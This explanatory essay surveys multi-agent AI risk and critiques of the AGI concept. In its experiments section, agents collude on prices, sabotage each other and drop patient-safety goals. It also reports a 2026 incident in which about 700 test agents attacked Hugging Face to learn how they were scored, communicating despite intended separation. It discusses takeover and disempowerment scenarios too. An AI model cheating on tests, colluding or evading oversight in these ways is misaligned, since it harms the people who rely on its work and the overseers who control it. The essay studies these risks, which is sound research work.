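| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole network | After a language model had rewritten news articles eight times, correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
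| Selection pressures | Training, developers or customers favour harmful traits | In a game where later generations inherited successful strategies, cooperation stayed at 80–90% among Claude models but often fell below 60% among Gemini models |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that they cannot withdraw | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated |
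| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | A termite colony builds a mound, which a single termite could not do |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents | One doctored image can spread hostile instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

This list is broader than the 2025 definition of dangerous AI, which concerns an agent's incentive to harm others. The two driving models had the same goal and no such incentive, but they still blocked the road. The definition alone would miss failures of this kind. The list covers them but gives little indication of which agents are powerful enough for a failure to matter.

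The two also differ on obedience. Hammond and colleagues stress that AI agents can conflict even if each does exactly what its owner wants, because the owners' interests may differ. For example, two obedient agents could fight over a water supply on behalf of two cities.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict the problems that emerge when agents interact. That may be too strong, since a developer who knew both driving rules could have foreseen the blocked road. But developers who build their agents separately may have no reason to compare their rules.

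### A market crash and a rise in petrol prices

The best-known failure of interacting algorithms occurred on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Programs were trading so fast that volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that these high-frequency programs did not cause the crash, but according to Hammond and colleagues, they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

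The crash is good evidence that simple programs can do a lot of damage together without general intelligence. It did not depend on any program having an incentive to crash the market, and most of the programs' owners would presumably have preferred a calm market. The programs' speed made the crash worse because people could not react as fast. Trading stopped temporarily during the crash, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for other groups of interacting AI systems. A pause is easier to arrange on a stock exchange than in a war, where the side that stops first might lose.

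Pricing algorithms are an example of agents that do gain from the harm. Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or low price every day. Each earns 6 if both charge the high price and 4 if both charge the low price. A station that undercuts its rival earns 9 that day, while the rival earns 1.

Undercutting earns the station more for one day, but if the rival then switches to the low price for good, the station earns 9, 4 and 4 over three days, or 17 in total, instead of the 18 it would have earned by keeping its price high. An algorithm that learns by trial and error could discover this without any message from its rival or instruction to collude. Drivers would pay more, even though there would be no agreement for a court to find.

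Experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein, which Hammond and colleagues review, found that independent learning algorithms can learn to collude in simple simulated markets. Assad and colleagues studied a real market, German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. They found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% where stations had competitors, and by 28% where only two stations competed. A 28% increase would raise a margin of 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents. The larger increase in two-station markets is consistent with collusion, since a seller can learn the responses of a single rival more easily.

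Other researchers have since found evidence of algorithmic collusion among sellers competing to have their offers shown most prominently on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. Collusion becomes harder if sellers can change prices only in larger steps, and researchers have also reduced it by intervening while the algorithms learn. Most of this work concerns simple algorithms in narrow markets, and far fewer studies have examined pricing by language models.

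Pricing programs can produce strange prices without colluding. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Nobody gained from that, so it resembles the flash crash more than the petrol station case.

### From market failures to existential catastrophe

Petrol prices and a brief crash are far from an existential catastrophe. Richard Ngo, whose "second species" argument was about AI systems taking control from people, makes four claims about training and four about deployment in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. One deployment claim is that poor coordination between many AGIs is a major source of existential risk. Ngo is not convinced of this one. He has seen little compelling explanation of how interactions between many AI systems could be catastrophic if each served its user.

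The researcher Andrew Critch argues that people might struggle to use powerful AI systems safely together even if every system obeyed its owner. He offers the flash crash as an analogy, but a commenter on Ngo's post thought the occasions when states nearly started a nuclear war would be a better one. AI systems might coordinate better than governments, but they might also control more destructive technology, and there could be thousands of owners instead of a few nuclear powers.

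The nuclear comparison makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, but it places much of the danger in the weapons and their owners rather than in the AI systems. AI Impacts notes that even if advanced AI made destructive competition worse on balance, it is not obvious that the damage would reach an existential scale. The market evidence shows that interaction can cause harm that nobody intended, but the claim that such harm could lead to extinction rests on argument.

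Another of Ngo's eight claims is that conflict between AGIs could cause suffering on a very large scale. An agent might threaten something terrible to force another agent to give way, and then carry out the threat. It would threaten whatever its target least wants, so threats against an AI system that shared human values would probably involve things that people find horrifying. Designers therefore have a reason to build systems that neither make such threats nor give in to them.

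### Learning among rivals

Interaction may also affect what kind of agent a developer produces. Ngo argues from human evolution, in which rivals constantly set each other challenges of about the right difficulty, and cooperation led to language. AlphaGo learned in a similar way by playing against itself, so developers might one day train AGI among other agents.

Training AI agents together could be dangerous. Competition with other people may have given humans their skill at deception and their desire for power, and an AI system that only learned to answer questions might acquire less of both. Safety methods that reward good behaviour might also work less well, because agents that train together can learn skills that nobody rewarded directly. Hammond and colleagues mention a simple game of hide-and-seek in which agents learned sophisticated ways to use tools.

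Ngo notes, however, that agents in a group could learn to follow its norms, which would be harder to teach to one agent alone. A commenter points out that human honesty also evolved in groups. Another replies that honesty benefited people because groups could punish lying, and that an AI system dealing with people might face no such penalty. Both comments are consistent with the view that training among other agents can teach either honesty or deception, depending on which succeeds. Agents might also be honest only with each other, so a developer would have to make sure that the norms covered people too.

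### If one system outgrows the rest

The most serious objection to a concept based on relations between agents is that these relations may soon stop mattering. If one AI system improved itself much faster than its competitors, it could end up with more power than everyone else combined. Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single top decision-maker a "singleton". If the AI system held that position, no other agent could compete with it or punish it, and it would need nothing from people. Only its abilities and goals would matter, as the AGI concept and Carlsmith's argument assume.

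Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), collects the reasons for expecting this outcome. An AI project would have no disloyal employees to leak its secrets, and its parts would all work towards the same goal. Even if rivals discovered the leader's better method, they would need time to copy it, and the leader could use that time to disable them. There is also a historical precedent, since Europeans with guns and ocean-going ships defeated many societies that had neither.

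Wu replies that a lead does not guarantee control. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until 1945, and even then the United States did not rule the world. Rivals would need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. Ngo cites the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that the first AGIs will enter a world full of AI systems nearly as good. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so if many people are trying, somebody will probably build that version first.

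Christiano's argument is persuasive about the first AGI, but the gap could widen afterwards. Suppose a rival is eight weeks behind the leader. If ability by some measure doubles every four weeks, the leader is 4 times as able as its rival, and if it doubles every week, 256 times. Much of the disagreement about singletons is therefore about the speed of improvement, and people who expect a very fast takeoff have good reason to care less about relations between AI systems.

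Even people who expect one system to win have to consider the period before it does. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a "first-strike instability", in which anyone who believes that another project will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to destroy that project first. This belief alone could cause a war between groups that would otherwise have left each other alone, even if AGI were impossible.

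Wu also argues that people would be safer among several competing AI systems than under one. A system might protect people from a rival because the rival would gain more from their extinction than the protector would. This protection would be unreliable, because it would last only while some powerful system gained from human survival, and the systems might also collude at people's expense. But a single ruling system could exterminate people whenever it chose, so having several would give an attempt at extermination more ways to fail.

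### What the older argument already covers

Another objection is that none of this is new. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* already covers a takeover by many AI systems. One of its three conditions, strategic awareness, also requires a system to take other agents into account.

Carlsmith's argument covers only catastrophes in which every contributing AI system seeks power in ways nobody intended. It therefore excludes a war between AI systems that faithfully serve hostile governments.

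The 2025 definition adds less for systems that do seek power against people's wishes. By focusing on when such a system would gain from harming people, it could help an inspector decide which of two equally able systems is more urgent. The one that still needs human technicians may leave more time to respond.

### Rivals that leave each other alone

Agents with conflicting goals often coexist. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, argues from biology and human history that an AGI with goals unlike ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, perhaps because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could wipe out most jellyfish but find it easier to swim elsewhere, and they ignore plankton.

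He also argues that greater ability gives no reason to expect a larger share of outcomes to be catastrophic, because an AGI that could easily eliminate people could also easily avoid them or find new ways to work with them.

This last step does not follow, because reducing the resources that two options require by the same factor can change which one is better. Suppose that eliminating a rival uses 10 units of resources and frees 2, for a net loss of 8, while avoiding the rival uses 4 and frees none, so avoidance is better. If greater ability cuts the resources each option uses to a tenth, elimination uses 1 unit and still frees 2, for a net gain of 1, while avoidance loses 0.4. Elimination is then better.

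The many peaceful cases in the biological record are also weak evidence about two species that want the same land and energy, because most pairs of species want different things. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have destroyed rainforest species through indifference. Even if each AI system poses only a small risk of catastrophe, the combined risk can be large. If 50 powerful systems each had an independent 1% chance of successfully turning on people, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39%.

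His standard for a catastrophe is also more lenient than the existential one. He considers the possibility that an AGI would domesticate people, and compares their lives to those of Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. He does not regard this as catastrophic, although it would permanently disenfranchise humanity, to use Bales's term.

His argument is still useful against any view that different goals naturally lead to conflict. It is consistent with the 2025 definition, under which power alone does not determine what an agent will do. Bees are safe from deliberate extermination because people need pollination and cannot easily replace it. The technicians had the same kind of protection before the robots arrived.

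### What an AI system would recognise as power

All these arguments depend on people being able to tell what an AI system would gain from harming them. Wang questions this in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025). Most arguments that link power-seeking to catastrophe rest on the assumption that an AGI's world model, its internal picture of how the world works, will resemble a human one. If it does not, the system might not seek money, territory or any other familiar kind of power.

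Wang does not offer this as reassurance. A system with an alien world model could discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of, so people would not know what to guard. The assumption seems more likely to hold for systems that learn mainly from human writing, since they also take in human ideas about money and governments. It is less likely to hold for a system that learns mostly from its own experiments or from other AI systems.

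The problem affects estimates of an agent's relations as well as estimates of its goals. In the example with the technicians, the human inputs were worth 4 to the agent, so harm would have yielded only 1. But if the agent wrongly valued them at 1, it would expect harm to yield 4, more than the 3 from leaving people alone. An inspector who correctly calculated the agent's interests would expect it to keep the peace, but the agent would act on its mistaken estimate and attack the people it still needed.

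## When the dangerous system is a group of agents

An inspector who tested the thousand cooperating agents of Case D one at a time would find no candidate for AGI, but the group may be able to do things that no single agent could. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a system's behaviour emergent if it arises from interaction and nobody could deduce it from the individual components. If the danger of Case D is emergent, the inspector could not deduce it from tests of individual agents.

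A group of agents can differ from its members in ability and behavior. AGI is defined by ability, so people looking for it could miss a group that behaves worse than its members but is no more capable.

### General ability without a general system

The idea that general ability could come from many limited systems is older than today's AI agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". *AI Services (CAIS)* distinguishes a service, which does a set task with limited resources and time, from an agent-like AGI, which pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe.

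The services together become general because some of them develop new ones. When no existing service can do a task, the development services build one that can. The collection could eventually cover every task without any part of it being a general agent. Drexler also argues that such a collection is not equivalent to a single agent pursuing one goal, even if each service behaves like a rational agent within its own task. The usual takeover argument, which depends on an agent having large-scale goals, would therefore not apply to it directly.

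Drexler accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous AGI agents and give more power to people who want to do harm. He also leaves open how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services, which is close to the question that Case D raises.

AI companies have since taken a somewhat different course, training large general-purpose models and adapting them to many tasks. The members of a group are therefore often copies of one such model with different instructions and tools.

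More recent writers have applied the idea to such agents. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, suggested that AGI might emerge from many interacting specialist agents without anyone designing it. A few months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) developed this into the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which holds that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it.

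In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone, because each lacks a skill or tool that another has.

Division of labour could make a group of agents much more likely to complete a task than a single agent. In a hypothetical task with ten steps, all of which must succeed, an agent with a 50% chance at each step would complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. A group that gave every step to a specialist with a 95% chance would complete it about 60% of the time. The gain would be smaller if the specialists misunderstood each other when handing over work.

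### Would a network get there first?

Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of agents to grow for economic reasons. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to a suitable one. Networks grow faster when connecting agents costs firms less, and shared communication standards reduce that cost. A network might gain general ability slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of distributing the work.

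The argument gives a good reason to expect large networks of agents, but it doesn't show that a network will become general before any single model does. A business that can buy one model that does everything doesn't have to coordinate several. OpenAI already thought that GPT-6 Astra, a single model, probably marked the onset of AGI. By late 2026, groups of broadly able agents seem at least as relevant as patchworks of narrow ones. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) discusses such groups, in which every member is generally intelligent and can take on any role.

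A patchwork AGI might also be hard to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough domains to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

To apply this test fairly, an inspector would have to give a single agent the same resources as the group. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, many of the improvements from using several agents come from processing more text. Anthropic's multi-agent research system uses 3.75 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent. If one agent could do the same work with 3.75 times its usual number of tokens, the group would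 be a convenient way to use more tokens rather than a new kind of intelligence. However, a single agent often cannot use the extra tokens well, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

People complicate the test too, because almost any group counts as general if it includes enough human experts. A network of AI agents might hire a chemist to run an experiment, for example. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and people did only narrow tasks. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but an inspector would need to find out who was really making the decisions.

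### Can a group have agency that its members lack?

Takeover arguments depend on agency as well as ability. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that agency too can arise from interaction. Their concept of "functional agency" has three conditions:

- **Action generation:** the system uses information from its surroundings to produce actions that serve an objective.
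- **Outcome model:** it represents how actions are related to outcomes.
- **Adaptation:** when that relationship changes, it adjusts its behaviour so that it still does at least as well.

A thermostat meets only the first condition, so it lacks functional agency. Other systems can have it to different degrees. In the rating by Miehling and colleagues, a language model has learned only which responses tend to go with which prompts. A self-driving car can also predict the effects of its steering and braking, and a person can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

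An online shop run by three simple programs could illustrate the argument. One program changes the prices, another estimates how each change affected sales, and the third uses those estimates to rewrite the first program's instructions. None of them meets all three conditions alone, but together they pursue sales and adjust when customers change their habits. An inspector who checked each program separately for agency would not find it.

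Functional agency is much weaker than the agentic planning and strategic awareness in Carlsmith's argument. A system can have it by choosing the means to a goal that someone else has set. Miehling and colleagues also rely mainly on reasoning and research from other fields, so their paper gives a reason to test groups for agency but does not show that dangerous groups have it.

Ngo expects a group to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI, because its members may pursue different goals. He adds that competition among them could still push the group towards dangerous behaviour. The members' goals would differ less if they were identical copies with the same instructions.

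### What groups can do

Experiments on the capability of agent groups have produced mixed results. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The copies shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and developed specialities. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate copies that could not communicate, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

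Per token, the coordinated group found about three times as many flaws as the separate agents. But it could search anywhere, and roughly half of its discoveries were outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to examine. Within the core code, Anthropic considered the two methods comparable. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from freedom to choose where to look. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so they were useful in combination.

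In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups did worse than a single agent. Four agents each received some of the facts relevant to a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and those favouring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups tended to agree based on what everyone already knew, before anyone argued from the facts that the others lacked.

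Adding agents therefore does not reliably make a group more capable. It helps most when the agents can work on parts of a task separately, such as searching many files, and it may worsen performance when the answer depends on combining what different agents know. The thousand agents in Case D divide their work successfully by definition, but real groups may not.

### How groups behave

Other experiments examine how agents behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to groups running on the same model. Ten were consulting projects based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects: a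 news recommender and a program for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat.

A language model graded the consulting proposals for business value and for compliance with the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded cases where an agent refused the job. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a group or a single agent wrote them also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

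The agents' messages suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some others raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The higher business scores are weak evidence that groups are more capable, and the results are more informative about how groups behave. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that business goals conflicted with ethical ones. A system can therefore score higher on the business goals just by giving less weight to the ethical ones.

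The results also depend on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores between groups and single agents nearly disappeared in the consulting and medical tasks but stayed the same in the news task. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent difference. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and groups of GPT-5-mini had trouble even sending emails in the right format. Working in a group made only some models behave worse, and only on some tasks.

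In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built on that study and looked for the cause. Their software teams had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In the medical task, the team wrote a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500.

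No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 patients and discharging the rest would cost $1,445 on average. The experiment measured which goal each team gave up. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below those of a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis detection | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
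| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

A fall of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who tested the model alone, or tested a team only on the news task, would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

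Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and repair it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. The researchers used another language model to identify the behaviours in the records, so the estimates depend partly on that model's judgement.

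Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought most of the teams back to about the level of a single agent. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

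Safety instructions can also have different effects in different languages. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations of agent groups in 16 languages, using three families of models. In English, adding more agents with safety instructions to a group of ten reduced an index of harmful group behaviour by about 1.8 standard deviations. In Japanese, it increased the index by about 0.8. It reduced the index in eight of the 16 languages, and had no effect or increased it in the other eight.

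The improvement in English appeared in all three model families, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. Fukui used small or older models and put the safety instructions in their prompts, so the results may not apply to safety training or to the best models of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests a group of agents only in English should not assume it will behave the same way in other languages.

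When agents have conflicting instructions, their behavior can quickly get worse. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Nearly all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most of those with two older models ended by force or not at all. In a separate pricing game, agents that could talk privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents that could not talk still matched each other's prices.

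### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents acting together against people's wishes occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many separate agents. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

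Unintended faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as instructed, but the agents looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they thought it would help the group. The agents in METR's earlier risk report had broken rules for similar reasons.

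The investigation had several limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The researchers could not run the internal model themselves. The records were far too long for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

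A test of one copy could have measured its hacking skill, and might have shown that it would cheat when a task was impossible. But with no other agents present, the test could not have shown how readily the copy would join a project another agent had started, or that the agents would risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it says this is hard to confirm without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them. During the period METR studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they wanted.

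### Ability or numbers?

The number of agents alone does not explain the attack, because a large group makes an unlikely success probable only if each member's own chance is not too small. If each of the 1,200 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making some crucial discovery, the chance that at least one would make it was about 70%, and that agent would then share it with the rest. But if each agent's chance were one in a million, the group's chance would be only about 0.1%.

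The calculation assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. When Anthropic had 30 agents begin building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their part of the project. Copies that make similar choices will tend to miss the same things, so 1,200 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

The comparison of coordinated groups searching for software flaws also points to ability. A group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while a group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents arranged the same way found 41. For the Hugging Face attack, nobody has published a comparison that varies the model and the number of agents separately, which is needed to tell their effects apart. The 95% figure doesn't separate them either, because it could mean that the internal model was more able or more inclined to cheat, or only that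 OpenAI was running more copies of it.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for some time before the attack took part in it, according to METR. Neither their ability nor their number explains why so many joined in. If hundreds of people had received the same invitation, some would probably have refused and a few might have reported it. But copies of one model share its dispositions, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in nearly all of them. This is a reason to keep testing single agents, but with simulated colleagues that ask them to do things they should refuse. A developer could run such a test before releasing a model, without assembling a thousand agents.

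### Wrong concept or wrong unit?

One response to this evidence is that AGI is the wrong concept. A group of agents can be dangerous without being general, since a team that was good only at hacking could do great damage. A network might also become general so gradually that no one could ever announce the arrival of a particular system. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

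The opposite response is that AGI is the right concept but people have applied it to the wrong unit. Ngo, who attributes human dominance to cooperation, suggests it might be useful to think of a whole group of cooperating agents as one AGI. Anthropic argues in a description of its research system that even generally intelligent agents face limits when they work alone. If human dominance came from groups, the argument that general intelligence makes AI dangerous was always about groups, and an inspector should test Case D as a whole for AGI. The thousand agents would then receive a single score out of 100. Their shared records might even make up for each agent's lack of long-term memory.

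This second view deals well with the fear of an AI takeover, but it requires deciding where the group ends. In the Hugging Face case, the relevant group could be the 1,200 agents that communicated, the 700 that attacked, or the few that handed out most of the work. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* doubts that there is a natural boundary between one AI system and many. One possible test is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and to count them as two systems if both would keep pursuing goals. By this test, the thousand agents of Case D would be many systems, even though their danger comes from the connections that the test removes.

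The number of possible groups is another difficulty. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and nobody could test every combination of the agents now in use. An inspector can realistically examine only the groups that people run, together with their tools and permissions. METR's assessments of whole companies already come close to this. But a company can assess a group it has assembled much more easily than one that forms when customers' agents meet on the internet.

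Tomašev and colleagues propose confining such groups to controlled markets, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, where people check the agents' outputs before they have effects outside. The Hugging Face agents communicated even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, so it would be unwise to rely on separation alone. The proposal also includes safeguards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation.

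Tests for dangerous capabilities, planning or influence also need to assess the group instead of the individual agent, so this requirement is not a reason to prefer either the concept of AGI or its rivals.

The results on conduct are a more serious problem for the AGI concept, because testing the group instead of a single model does not solve it. The teams that built the sepsis program behaved very differently once one member was responsible for safety, even with the same models. Two groups could therefore score the same on general ability but differ greatly in how much harm they would do. An inspector who tested the right group for AGI would learn what it could achieve, but would also need to know who in it was responsible for stopping the group.

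## Harm without any dangerous system

The thousand agents in Case D at least form a group that an inspector could test. In Case E, the economy of AI services, each service does a limited job and obeys its owner, and the services share no goal. The most radical critics of the AGI concept argue that such an arrangement could cause a catastrophe. The arrangement would be an extreme example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural cause. An inspector could check every AI system and every team of systems and find nothing dangerous.

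### A production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. One of them, "The Production Web", goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, even settling disputes between staff.
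2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together, they need nothing from other companies.
4. One firm adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have no human workers left. The workers get generous retirement packages.
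5. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Competition law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods.
6. People realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until nobody can live.

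Two other versions end the same way. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the other, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because disrupting one part doesn't stop it, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Likewise, shutting down one company in the story would achieve little, because the pressure to produce more would remain and a competitor would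 take its place.

The story is only partly an example of harm without a dangerous system. By the last step, the firms are powerful and well defended, pursue objectives that nobody chose, and no longer need people. As a group, they would meet several of the earlier definitions of a dangerous system. But an assessment at that point would come too late for governments to act. At the second step, when governments still could, there is only some popular office software to assess.

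One reader of the post objects that the biggest problems concern agency and that the story distracts from them. Critch considers the two views compatible, as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the body. He recommends both giving AI agents strong preferences against marginalising people and reducing the competitive pressure.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why such a process might turn against people. They make six claims:

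1. The economy, culture and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
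5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the failures grow together, people will probably lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The implicit influence in the second claim is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Payments for labour make up about 60% of the US economy. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which is one reason many of them came to provide schools and voting rights.

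Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. Citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Suppose a bad policy cuts workers' earnings, and the tax they pay, by a fifth. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from workers loses 16% of the total. If taxes on AI profits have replaced most of that revenue, so that workers supply only 5%, the same policy costs the government 1%. The government then has much less reason to avoid the policy, even though no AI system has done anything wrong.

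Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves would not have this limit.

One part of society might make up for a failure in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics.

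They describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than ever but have little say, and a more severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. They consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss of human potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence over important objectives and every realistic means of restoring it. People can keep that influence without supervising every decision. By this standard, a comfortable population that could still change the rules would not have suffered an existential catastrophe.

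### Many smaller harms

Gradual disempowerment need not involve any sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow process that does end in one, which it calls accumulative risk. A series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

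| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, to almost everything | Through particular connections, such as from markets to politics |
| Development | Rapid acceleration | A slow build-up with partial recoveries, then collapse |

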